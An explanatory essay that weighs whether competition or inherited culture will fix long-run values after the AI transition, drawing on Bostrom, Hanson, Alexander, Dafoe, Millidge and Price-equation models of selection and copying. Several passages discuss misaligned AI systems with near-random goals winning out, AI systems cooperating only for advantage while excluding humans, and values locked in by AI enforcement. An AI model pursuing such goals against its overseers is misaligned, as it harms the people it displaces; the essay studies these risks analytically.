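# Whether competition or inherited culture will decide which values last after the transition to advanced AI

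## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Some people who want to improve the distant future are trying to make public life less hateful and dogmatic before advanced artificial intelligence (AI) arrives. They expect today's values to survive in the people, laws and machines that go through the AI transition, the period in which AI systems take over most economic, military and research work from people. Others with the same long-term concerns think this effort will have no lasting effect. They expect companies, states and AI systems to keep competing after the transition, and they think the winners will set the values of the future regardless of the political culture of the 2020s.

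Two colleagues at a charitable foundation might disagree about whether to fund a programme that brings hostile party activists together. One supports it because he thinks a country with fewer fanatics will build and govern AI more decently. The other thinks the money would be wasted. She says that in a thousand years the world will belong to whoever grew fastest, and the programme will have made no visible difference.

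Both colleagues have real counterparts. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that works on preventing extreme suffering, published recommendations for better political discourse in March 2022 because it considers advancing politics over the long term most important. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that less political polarisation would arguably lower the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The sceptical colleague could cite *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay that builds on an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. It argues that unless something fixes values early, the agents whose values best suit them to survive, multiply and expand will end up with most of the resources. Its author is sure that this selection pressure exists but acknowledges uncertainty about its strength.

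### What people want, and how it changes

A final value is something an actor wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an actor wants because it helps to get something else, as money, security and territory do. A woman who saves for a cottage by the sea wants the money instrumentally, since she could stop saving if somebody gave her the cottage, while her wish to live by the sea may be a final value.

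Most everyday politics is about means rather than final values. David Althaus, a researcher who has written at length about fanaticism, made this point in a forum discussion. He said that arguments about how to create jobs or make things affordable could fade in a world of great abundance, while disagreements over final values would remain, possibly with no room for trade or compromise. The distinction also matters for the sceptic's case. Nearly every winner of a long competition will want resources, because resources help with almost any plan, but we can infer little from that alone about what the winner will do with them.

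One way values spread or fade is selection, in which the mix of values changes because holders of some values gain resources, successors or territory faster than others. For example, suppose a street has two bakeries. One baker closes on Sundays out of religious conviction. The other opens all week, earns more and buys up shops across the town, until most of the town's bakeries belong to people who see nothing wrong with Sunday trading. The mix of values among bakers has changed even though no baker has changed her mind.

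Now suppose the devout baker foresees losing her business and stays open by working Sundays too, against her conscience. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the wider danger that things people care about will be lost because actors that give them up outcompete those that keep them.

If she holds out instead and teaches her daughter to keep the shop closed on Sundays, that is cultural inheritance, the passing of values from one generation, institution or system to the next by teaching, imitation, law or design. The definition is deliberately broad, so it also covers an AI company that trains a new model to be honest.

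The grandchildren may also keep the shop closed on Sundays, but mostly for the football. Nobody taught them to care less about the Sabbath, and caring less gained them no customers. This kind of change, which neither selection nor deliberate transmission explains, is called drift. It is a problem for both colleagues at the foundation because a carefully taught value can fade even if no competitor displaces it.

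Two more terms describe how long early conditions continue to matter. Path dependence is the lasting influence of starting conditions on the outcome. The streets of an old town may still follow centuries-old farm lanes, even though all the houses are new. The council could build a straight road through the middle, so the influence of the lanes isn't necessarily permanent. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become stable for a very long time and are very hard to reverse. A small-scale example is a trust whose deed forbids any change of purpose, so that a century later the trustees are still paying for horse troughs that are hardly needed.

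Work on political culture can make sense even without lock-in, the permanent fixing of values, though people often argue as if it couldn't. If the mix of values at the start of the transition even loosely affects the odds of what follows, then improving that mix has some lasting effect. A sceptic therefore has to show that competition would erase the influence of the starting mix, not just that lock-in won't happen.

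### Three questions inside one

The claim that competition will decide the values of the future conflates three questions: which actors will win, which values the winners will hold, and whether those values will trace back to today's culture.

In a hypothetical shipping trade, two families own rival lines. One is devout and gives its surplus to missions, while the other spends its surplus on paintings. The devout family owns the deeper harbour, which takes bigger ships, and after thirty years its rival sells its business. Competition favoured the devout family because of its harbour, but the family inherited its values from its grandparents, and the profits of the whole trade now go to missions. An observer who knew only that the competition was fierce could have guessed that the winner would have a good harbour, but not whether it would fund missions or paintings.

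The outcome changes if the devout family gives so much to missions that it cannot afford the bigger ships. Then the art collectors win because of what the two families valued. How much selection affects final values depends on whether holding a particular value puts an actor at a disadvantage in the contest, which can differ from one value to the next.

In another version, the devout family wins but hands the firm to hired managers, who slowly come to run it for their own purposes. The firm's values then come from the managers rather than from competition or the grandparents. Advanced AI could play the managers' role. Will Aldred, commenting on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, noted that it appears difficult to align AI, that is, to make a system pursue the goals its makers intended. Where the makers fail, he expected the resulting values to be closer to a random draw than to anything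 evolution and culture had favoured. Neither colleague at the foundation would then be right, because the AI systems would win and their goals would have little to do with party politics in the 2020s.

Each question needs its own argument. A sceptic who proves that competition will be harsh has evidence about which actors will survive, but must still show that harsh competition also determines what the survivors want for its own sake. A reformer who proves that the winners will keep the values they started with must still show that those values come from the wider culture, since they might instead come from a few hundred engineers or one head of state.

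### What counts as fanaticism

Ideological fanaticism is narrower than strong belief. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay by Althaus and co-authors, defines it by three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each trait comes in degrees, and the most dangerous form combines high levels of all three.

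An uncle who is certain his party is right about everything and calls the other party's voters enemies of the nation has two of the traits, but he does not meet the definition if he would never hurt those voters or cheer anyone who did. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence. The essay also imagines a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs only as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. His views are vile, but because he isn't certain of them, somebody could in principle talk him out of them.

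Fanaticism is a state of mind, while totalitarianism is a system of government. Althaus and his co-authors focus on fanaticism partly because Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they ruled. Their other reason is that a small group controlling a very capable AI system might not need a state to do harm on the largest scale, as people have until now. They also distinguish fanaticism from malevolence, by which they mean traits such as sadism and psychopathy. The serial killer Ted Bundy had virtually no ideology, and many fanatics will die for a cause, which self-centred people seldom do.

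The definition is much clearer than the number of people who fit it. The essay roughly estimates 500 million to 1 billion, or 6 to 12% of humanity, based largely on surveys of support for ideological violence. Some of the survey questions don't measure even that. For example, one question for Americans is whether God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of society, and a person can agree without wishing to hurt anybody. The estimate shows that human values vary a great deal, but it is probably too high as a count of people with all three traits, although social pressure to hide such views lowers it.

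### Why a small share of influence could matter

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The nearest familiar comparison is factory farming. People kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's figure for 2020, and many of those animals live in miserable conditions. But factory farming is not large enough to count as an s-risk, according to *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018), because an s-risk would have to exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

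Factory farming also illustrates an incidental harm, since the farmer wants cheap meat and the suffering is a by-product. An s-risk is agential when someone causes the suffering on purpose. Baumann traces the wish to cause suffering to sadism, hatred between groups and the desire for revenge. Fanatics could cause agential s-risks because some of them want their enemies to suffer as an end in itself, beyond what deterrence or control would require.

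Althaus and his co-authors add a reason to think that such wishes will matter more as technology improves. Most deaths today come from disease, old age and accidents, which nobody intends. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen steeply since 1800, and a far more powerful civilisation could presumably prevent most of the rest. What happens after that depends increasingly on what powerful agents want. This reasoning is sound for harms that everyone wants to end, but it works less well for harms that are by-products of other goals. Better technology has multiplied the number of animals on factory farms through indifference, not hatred. A future run by efficient, indifferent competitors could repeat this with other victims, perhaps including digital minds if such minds can suffer.

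To find out how common the wish for extreme punishment is, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They counted respondents as worrying only if they agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever. Between 11 and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

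These numbers are startling, but they call for a lot of caution. The samples came from online panels and do not represent their countries, many people contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and agreeing with a sentence about hell has no consequences for the respondent. The correlations with fanaticism are also modest, between 0.26 and 0.37. The survey is decent evidence that the sentiment exists in very different cultures, including largely secular ones, but poor evidence of how many people would act on it.

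The number who would act might not need to be large. The governments that the essay classes as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, control about 0.5% of the world's economic output today, which is some comfort. But the harm a regime can do depends on the absolute size of what it controls. The Milky Way may contain billions of habitable planets, and 1% of just one billion is ten million. This is why Althaus and his co-authors worry about a future in which fanatics permanently control even a small share. The sceptic must also show more than that competition would make fanatics rare, since much of the danger would remain.

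None of this makes the outcome likely. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less probable than extinction. It adds that this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. The reason to care is that the harm would be very large and someone might still be able to prevent it.

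AI makes that chance look time-limited. In late 2026 people still run most of the world's economy, armies and laboratories, but several American companies and China are competing to build AI that could take over such work. When Althaus and his co-authors wrote in February, none of these competitors had a lead that the others could not close. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI progress) will start within ten years at more than one in three. It describes how decision-makers could then make the values of that moment last by giving an AI system the goal of enforcing a written constitution, storing copies of that system in many places, and checking every later system against the original. One reader asked in reply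 whether natural selection would not simply continue if there were several such systems with conflicting values, fighting until one wiped out another.

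## The argument that competition will decide which values last

That reader had put most of the sceptic's case into one question. If several AI systems with conflicting values can keep fighting, then writing good values into one of them settles nothing. But the sceptic wants a stronger conclusion, that the political culture of the 2020s will leave no trace, and for that she needs four premises:

1. Competition continues after the AI transition.
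2. Some final values do better in that competition than others.
3. Actors do not copy their values so faithfully that selection has nothing to act on.
4. The outcome does not depend on where the competitors started.

People who make the argument rarely set these out separately, and any of them could be false while the rest are true.

Competition could stop if one state gained enough of a lead to rule all the others, or if the great powers signed a treaty they could enforce. Whoever held power then could keep their values for as long as the arrangement lasted, so those values would matter a great deal. Competition could also continue but become too mild to affect which values last. For example, a monastery whose endowment covers its expenses can ignore how much the brewery next door earns.

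If competition stays fierce but final values make no difference to success, as when the devout shipping family won because of its harbour, selection would favour no final value over any other. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, we should expect this outcome, because an actor with any final values can copy the most competitive strategy and so keep its share of influence. The sceptic's argument therefore works only if some values give their holders an advantage that others can't copy. Her best candidates are locust-like values, which consist only in growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, because an actor that holds them never spends anything on missions or paintings.

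The accuracy with which AI systems copy their values matters because selection works on differences. If every system passed its values to its successors without error, no new values would appear, and competition could only select among those present at the start. The winner's values would then have come from the people and companies that built the early systems. If the leading systems all had the same values, competition between them would have no differences in values to select among. Very inaccurate copying would also weaken the argument for competition, because successful actors must pass on whatever made them successful. When successors barely resemble their makers, random drift decides the outcome.

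The claim that the starting point doesn't matter gets the least attention. Merchants from many countries who trade at the same port might abandon any language that too few others speak, until only one is left after two generations. Competition between the languages would be intense, but the winner would depend on how many people spoke each one at the beginning. A few more ships from Lisbon could have made it Portuguese. If values spread like this, the colleague who wants fewer fanatics at the start has a good case even if competition governs the world completely.

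The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If each premise is 80% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

### Bostrom's joyless workers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued against the belief that evolution tends towards higher and more worthwhile forms of life. He described two ways evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent systems while eliminating everything we care about.

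In one scenario, people have moved their minds onto computers and can buy mental skills from specialists. Someone who can rent an excellent arithmetic module sees no reason to keep his own weaker arithmetic. He then replaces his memory for faces, his planning and his judgement in the same way, because minds that do so earn more. Eventually the work is done extremely well, but nobody is left who experiences anything.

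In the other, the workers may still be conscious, but they do nothing except work. Bostrom pointed out that we enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and sport because the disposition to enjoy them helped our ancestors survive and have children. That disposition may not keep helping. A sense of humour helps people make friends in a village, but it may only slow down a mind that exists to make shipping slightly cheaper.

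Enjoying things takes time and energy that a rival could put into work, which is a concrete reason to think that some final values will do worse than others. Bostrom presented this outcome as a possibility, though, and the first scenario depends on whether a mind can do every useful task without having experiences, which nobody can check at present. If pleasure and interest are the most efficient way for a mind to learn what is worth doing, competition will preserve them. Bostrom also thought that people might choose to end the competition. He argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss.

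### Hanson's copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson, whose idea *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* builds on, described one such economy in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. An employer who likes her em accountant can quickly get a second one by copying the first.

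Easy copying pushes wages down to subsistence, which just covers the cost of staying alive or, for an em, of staying switched on. Suppose running an em costs one dollar an hour and em accountants earn three. Anyone who makes another copy and pays for its hardware clears two dollars an hour, so people keep making copies until the growing supply of accountants lowers pay to about one dollar.

An em who wants to spend a tenth of her working hours playing the piano earns ninety cents for every dollar she costs. She has to give up the piano or find someone to subsidise her. Meanwhile, employers order thousands more copies of a colleague who doesn't want to play. The mix of values shifts as it did among the town's bakers, but much faster.

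Dafoe (2020) describes this world in *AI Governance* as one where machine agents have displaced humans economically, with no single moment when a superintelligence took over. He thinks it would lose most value that is not adapted to market competition, and he notes that Hanson tends not to emphasise this loss.

Hanson's world also illustrates how starting values could survive very harsh selection. He expected most ems to be copies of a tiny number of people, perhaps fewer than a thousand, because employers would want only the very best workers. The copies would inherit those people's beliefs along with their skills. For example, if the best accountant in the world hated heretics, and this didn't slow her work, there would soon be millions of accountants who shared her hatred.

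### Alexander's traps

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found the same pattern far outside the labour market in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He described multipolar traps, in which rivals can each get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Those who refuse fall behind, and once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead and all are worse off. Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen examples in Alexander's essay, and the one about fish farms is the easiest to follow in numbers.

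A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from any one farm costs every farm $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, every farm earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Each of the others has the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, every farm earns nothing again.

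So far the owners are acting against their values, like the baker who works Sundays. Selection among values begins only if the first polluter buys out neighbours whose values keep them from polluting. Alexander's essay covers both processes. A sceptic who cites it needs to specify which one she means, because people who act against their values under pressure may return to them when the pressure lifts.

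Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander's pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are, say, only 95% selfish. In the lake this is not enough. Suppose an owner cares as much about a dollar his neighbours lose as about five cents of his own. Switching off his filter gains him 299 dollars and costs the others 999, which bothers him about as much as losing 50 himself, so he still switches it off. He would leave it running only if he valued their losses at about 30 cents in the dollar or more. But slightly unselfish owners might vote for an inspector with the power to fine polluters, which would solve the problem much more reliably than private restraint.

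To explain why the world is not already terrible, Alexander named four things that hold the traps back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy human beings, and coordination. Technology could weaken several of them. Human workers have to sleep, for example, but an employer can run software all night. And a company has to offer something people want only as long as it needs human staff or customers, which it would not if it employed machines and sold to machines.

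Zvi thinks that people who despair over such traps treat the world as if it had perfect competition, where anyone who spends anything on a value other than strength does not survive. Real competition is usually much looser. For example, plenty of shops with lazy owners survive because they have a good location. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the traps to close soon, but it is weaker over a million years because even a slight disadvantage can add up over that time.

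Alexander's solution was what he called a Gardener, a power strong enough to protect human values and overrule competition. But in a passage that Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, he warns that anyone who could coordinate everything perfectly might turn out to be another Stalin.

### Dafoe's generalisation

Dafoe applies the argument to the companies and governments building AI. He argues first that a close race tempts competitors to do less safety testing so they can release their systems sooner. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model with a similar result, in which a high degree of competition can make the race to human-level AI riskier. Dafoe treats safety as one example of value erosion, because competitors in a high-stakes contest have the same reason to give up anything else that hurts their performance. He suggests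 that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies.

One of his examples comes from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress. Zuckerberg planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies. This is weak evidence of competitive pressure, because the head of a near-monopoly would want to say it whether or not it was true. But it suggests that talk of competition can weaken a value even where the competition is mild.

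In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that a group that gains an advantage from a new practice puts pressure on the others, which can adopt the practice or refuse and lose their resources to the fitter group. A country can keep its religion if it copies its neighbour's railways, but it may not be able to if it refuses and loses its land.

Many people object that technology and competition have advanced together for centuries while human life has improved. Dafoe (2022) answers that the improvement may have depended on the value of human labour. Industrial machines made workers more productive, and later economies needed educated, free people, so states that treated their citizens well also became rich and strong. AI could break this link if it replaces workers more than it helps them and if rulers no longer need public support. He adds that life did not obviously improve after the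 invention of farming, so a major new technology doesn't always benefit ordinary people.

If Dafoe is right, past progress is a poor guide to the future, because competition may just have happened to favor kinder outcomes for two hundred years. But this is a hypothesis about what caused that progress, and he says that much more work is needed. Competition may also stop well short of making rivals sacrifice everything. Dafoe describes a simple model in which two rational rivals keep raising the risk until one gives in, and each on average stakes about a third of what the prize is worth to him. Real leaders may do worse, since they can be proud, overconfident or inexperienced.

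Dafoe still treats political culture as relevant. He worries that social media have made political communities more polarised, because democracies that deliberate badly are less likely to shape AI well. He also thinks value erosion could end in the lock-in of bad values, so what people do before then could matter for a very long time.

These writers give little support to the claim that the starting point makes no difference. Alexander comes closest, because competitors in the traps he describes end up sacrificing everything they can. Bostrom and Dafoe write about what could happen if nobody intervenes, and Hanson's ems inherit a great deal from the few people they are copied from. The sceptic at the foundation can fairly cite all four on the danger of competition, but she has to make her own case that competition would erase the influence of the starting point.

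### Competition as the source of kindness

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepts that AI systems may compete intensely but doubts that the result would be worthless. He made this argument in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 and published the transcript in January 2026. He points out that human beings are products of ruthless competition. If that process always destroyed everything good, it could not have produced creatures who love their friends and feel bad about cheating.

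Competition produced cooperative creatures, Millidge argues, because cooperation is a very effective way to compete. A band of people who trust each other can defeat a larger number of loners. Cheats can exploit trust, so evolution also gave us anger at people who break their promises. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideas such as honour, justice and charity, which parents can teach their children. Millidge explains liberalism in the same way. It allowed people with different beliefs to work together, which helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

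Millidge and Alexander therefore disagree about slack, meaning spare resources that let an actor survive without doing its best. Alexander thinks slack protects human values. Millidge thinks it mostly leads to drift, which tends to produce strange things that we don't value either.

Cooperation isn't always the better choice, though, and a standard game shows when it is. Two traders meet repeatedly. If both deal honestly, each gains 3. If one cheats, he gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. In a single meeting, a trader gains more by cheating whatever the other does. But suppose one betrayal ends all trust between them, so each gains only 1 from every later meeting. Honesty then gains a trader at least as much on average as cheating if the chance of another meeting after each one is 50% or more. At exactly 50%, either choice gains him 6 on average.

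*Moloch's bargain*, a Language Log blog post, claims that the evolutionary forces in Alexander's essay apply to AI agents in exactly the same way as to people. Millidge gives good reasons to doubt that the match is exact. He names six conditions under which competition produces values like ours, and AI systems could fail to meet several of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
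|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Groups can restrain a bully | One system becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides lose by fighting | One system wants only paper clips and another only staplers, so they have little to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to stop betrayal | Systems read each other's thoughts so well that cheating becomes impossible, and those values lose their purpose |
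| Memory and reputation | Partners can reward honesty and punish betrayal | Systems will probably remember more than people do, but if they merge there may be no separate partners |
| Communication | Allies can make plans and settle disputes | Systems may do better than people, by passing their internal states to each other directly |
| Limited computation | People need simple rules, such as "do not steal", because they can't work out every case | Systems calculate each time whether betrayal pays, and need no rules |

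The last row matters most for the distinction between final and instrumental values. An honest trader may care about her customers, or she may have worked out that honesty is profitable for now. She would behave the same way in either case until honesty stopped being profitable. Millidge acknowledges that very capable AI systems might cooperate only because they calculate that it benefits them, and that they would then have no values in the sense moral philosophers mean. Such a civilisation could be peaceful and rich without anyone in it caring about anyone else, which is close to what Bostrom feared.

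A second difficulty, raised by some readers of the talk, is that AI systems could be kind and fair to each other and still leave humans out. The way people treat animals supports this worry. Humans evolved friendship and justice but still built factory farms, because chickens can't join a coalition or punish anyone for breaking a promise. People could be in a similar position once they have no labour to sell and no armies that matter.

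Millidge has shown that competition can produce kindness, which refutes the claim that it must destroy everything we value, but he hasn't shown that competition usually produces it. Under his own conditions, the outcome depends on facts about AI systems that nobody knows yet, and he calls his thoughts on what to do preliminary.

Millidge's reply also helps the reformer at the foundation less than it first seems to, because he disputes how bad the selected values would be but mostly grants that selection will decide them. A programme against fanaticism is unnecessary if competition makes the survivors decent whatever they were like at first, and futile if it makes them joyless. Either way, the money would make no lasting difference, as the sceptic claims.

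Near the end of the talk, however, Millidge says that the make-up of the first population of AI systems probably matters. He recommends making as many of them as possible well aligned, so that they can band together against the few that aren't. Such an alliance would succeed because its members were numerous at the start, as the Portuguese speakers were in the port. His advice makes sense only if the outcome depends on the starting point. That dependence gives the reformer a chance to affect the outcome, provided that fewer fanatics among people in the 2020s would also mean fewer AI systems with fanatical goals.

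## How selection and inheritance combine, in numbers

Even if having fewer fanatics today did lead to fewer fanatical AI systems later, competition might erase that improvement within decades or barely reduce it in a million years. Biologists face the same question about inherited traits, and their mathematics applies to anything that varies, multiplies and passes on some of its traits. We can use it to identify which quantities the two colleagues at the foundation disagree about, though not to determine who is right.

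### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to split any change in an average into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it like this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The change in the average trait equals a selection term, Cov(w, z), plus a transmission term, E(w Δz). The trait z could be the percentage of its profits that a shipping line gives to missions. The line's success, w, is its growth relative to the average, so a line with w = 1.2 increases its share of the trade by a fifth. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success and the trait, which is positive if lines that give more tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. Δz is the change in z from a line to its successor, and E(w Δz) is the average of those changes, weighted by w.

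Suppose two merchant families each carry half of a port's trade. One gives 10% of its profits to missions and the other gives nothing, so the average is 5%. A generation later, the generous family's share of the trade has shrunk to 40%. If neither family had changed its habits, the average would now be 4%, so selection lowers it by one percentage point. But a popular preacher has persuaded the heirs of both families to give two percentage points more than their parents did. The average therefore rises to 6%, even though giving reduced a family's share of the trade.

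The sceptic at the foundation expects the selection term to dominate in the long run. Her colleague's programme mainly affects the transmission term, because it changes what people teach each other.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulates a case where the two terms have opposite signs. In each generation, a thousand singers learned from five singers in the generation before. Singers with elaborate songs had more prestige and attracted more pupils, but the pupils forgot some of the surprising turns and filled in more obvious ones. Over 20 generations the songs became steadily simpler, even though selection favoured elaborate ones throughout.

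Nettle chose the numbers in his simulation, so it can't show how often this happens in real cultures. But he got almost the same decline when pupils picked their teachers at random, and again when simple songs attracted more pupils. We therefore can't conclude from a long trend in values alone that competition caused it.

In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations aren't directed. Nettle argues that culture is different, since people forget some of what they learn, tidy it up and adapt it for their own purposes. These changes help the reformer as long as people carry the values. If AI systems copied their values exactly, the transmission term would be close to zero for them too, as it is for genes.

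The equation is widely used, including by economists to model the evolution of firms, according to *The generalized Price equation* (2020), but some biologists think it is empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the advice that a football team should score more goals than its opponents. Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing, but replies that a child learning football does need to hear how a team wins. The sceptic can't get her conclusion from the algebra alone, so she has to find out how much a given value helps or hurts the people who hold it.

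Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the slope of success against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. The variance is small when nearly everyone holds the same values, so a rare value spreads slowly at first. A group with 1% of the world's resources that grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else gains about 0.02 percentage points of share in its first year. Once it holds half the resources, it gains about half a point a year.

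### How a small advantage adds up

The Price equation covers one step at a time. We need further assumptions to follow a population through many steps, as Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. The simplest is that each group grows at its own constant rate.

Odds are easier to work with here than shares. A group with 1% of all resources has odds of 1 to 99. Suppose its resources grow at rate a and everyone else's at rate b. After t years the group has multiplied its resources by e^(at) and the others have multiplied theirs by e^(bt), where e is about 2.718. The odds have therefore changed by a factor of e^((a − b)t). Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

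log-odds at the end = log-odds at the start + (a − b) × t

Epidemiologists use this formula to track new variants of a virus. Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* that when a coronavirus variant has a constant growth advantage, its log-odds rise in a straight line whose slope is the advantage.

The group with 1% starts with log-odds of minus the natural logarithm of 99, or about −4.6. Log-odds are zero at parity, so with an edge of 2 percentage points a year, the group reaches parity after 4.6 divided by 0.02, or about 230 years. It reaches 99% after another 230 years. A thousand years from the start, everyone else together holds about one part in five million.

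This calculation is the sceptic's strongest numerical argument. The time to parity depends on the logarithm of the group's starting share. If fanatics had such an advantage and kept it, a foundation-funded programme that halved their share before the contest began would delay parity by only about 35 years. Even a group that started with one millionth of the world's resources would reach parity in about 690 years.

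But the edge has to last, because when it varies, the total change in log-odds is the sum of the yearly edges, according to the model in *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment*. A movement that gains 2 points a year through fifty years of war and loses 2 points a year through fifty years of peace ends up where it began. Blanquart and colleagues describe a reversal of this kind in epidemics. A variant that spreads from person to person faster, without infecting more people in total, becomes relatively more common while the epidemic is growing and less common when it shrinks. Values that suit an age of expansion could likewise do badly once it ends.

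Edges are also hard to measure. British estimates of how much more transmissible the Alpha variant was than earlier strains fell from 89% to 54% between December and mid-January, even though the researchers had case counts and genetic samples. Nobody has comparable data on ideologies. The 2-point annual edge is convenient for the arithmetic, but there is no evidence that any value has kept an edge of that size for centuries.

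### When there is only so much room to grow

An edge of 2 percentage points is small relative to rivals' growth if they grow at 50% a year, but large if they grow at 1%. It may be more natural to define the edge as a fraction of the rivals' growth rate. The model in *Evaluating the Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Mutation D614G on Transmissibility and Pathogenicity* takes this form, with one variant growing at rate r and the other at r(1 + s). If rivals grow at 3% a year and s is 2%, the group with the edge grows at 3.06%.

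The log-odds then rise by s × r × t. Since r × t is the logarithm of the factor by which the rivals have grown in total, the same total growth produces the same rise whether it takes a century or ten thousand years. This holds even if growth speeds up along the way, provided that s stays the same.

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose civilisation grows from its present power use of about 2 × 10^13 watts to the whole output of the Sun, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. That is a factor of 19 trillion, or about 30.6 e-foldings (multiplications by e). With s at 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.02 × 30.6, or about 0.61, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The group that started with 1% ends with about 1.8%.

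| Group's edge, as a fraction of its rivals' growth rate | Factor by which its odds rise | Final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 21 | 18% |
| 15% | 98 | 50% |
| 30% | 9,600 | 99% |

At 3% a year, growth on this scale would take about 1,020 years. Over that time, a fixed edge of 2 percentage points would multiply the group's odds by about 700 million and leave its rivals with almost nothing. So "an edge of 2%" can mean near-total victory or almost no change, and people who argue about selection should say which they mean.

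The proportional version fits at least one important case, in which a group's growth depends on how much of its income it reinvests. A locust-like group that reinvests everything then grows about 2% faster than rivals who spend 2% of their income on paintings. Those rivals keep nearly all of their share, and they could spend about 13% on paintings before the locusts reached a half share. Even if civilisation expanded to a hundred billion stars like the Sun, that would add only about 25 e-foldings of growth, and rivals who spent 2% would still hold a share of about 97%.

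This should partly reassure people who think that any spending on what they love would get them outcompeted. But present-day societies consume most of what they produce. Much of that consumption supports growth by feeding and training workers, whereas in an economy run by machines it might be a pure loss to growth. If so, a society that kept consuming at today's rates would fall far below the bottom row of the table.

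The calculation also assumes that groups grow only into unclaimed resources and keep whatever they have. Conquest would break that assumption. If the 1% group seized 1% of its rivals' remaining resources every year, it would hold half of everything after 68 years, even if the total never grew. But its rivals could try the same thing, and they would start with 99 times its resources.

Endless turnover would have a similar effect more slowly. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* describes fly cells infected with two strains of the bacterium Wolbachia. The cultures were divided every week, which kept the number of cells within a limited range. In the paper's model, the log-odds of one strain still change at a constant rate, because the strains keep replacing themselves at different rates. Machines and power stations wear out too. If every replacement were open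 to competition and multiplied a group's odds by 1.02, the 1% group would reach 50% after about 230 rounds. At one round every twenty years, that would take less than 5,000 years, a short time compared with the billions of years the Sun has left. So a limit on growth protects the starting mix only if owners can also keep what they already have.

### Copying errors

So far every successor has kept its maker's values. Now suppose that a value gives its holders a growth advantage s in each round, but a fraction m of their successors fail to inherit it and become ordinary rivals. The value survives only if

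(1 + s)(1 − m) > 1

This is a simple case of the threshold in *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005), which multiplies each type's growth by the fraction of its offspring that stay true to type and compares the results. A 2% growth advantage can offset an error rate of just under 2%. If the error rate is 3%, the product is about 0.989 and the value dies out, even though its holders grow faster than everyone else. If the error rate is 1%, the value survives but levels off at 49% of the population, because some of its holders' successors keep losing it.

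A less efficient value can therefore win if its holders copy it more accurately. An advantage of 10% with an error rate of 10% gives 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, which is less than the 1.01 given by an advantage of 2% with an error rate of 1%.

Errors also accumulate when successors are made more often than selection can act. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, stresses this difference in timescale. If an AI system goes through ten generations between serious contests, and the value is lost in 0.5% of cases each generation, the loss between contests is nearly 5%. A 2% advantage per contest can't make up for that loss.

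Complicated values are more vulnerable to copying errors than simple ones. Frank describes the chemist Manfred Eigen's argument that high error rates limited the length of the first genetic sequences, since a longer sequence has more places for errors. By analogy, a moral code of a hundred rules, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost in copying, would be copied intact only about 90% of the time. A system whose only goal is growth has much less that could be lost. But the analogy is loose, because a designer can check a copy against the original and correct it, which the earliest molecules could not do.

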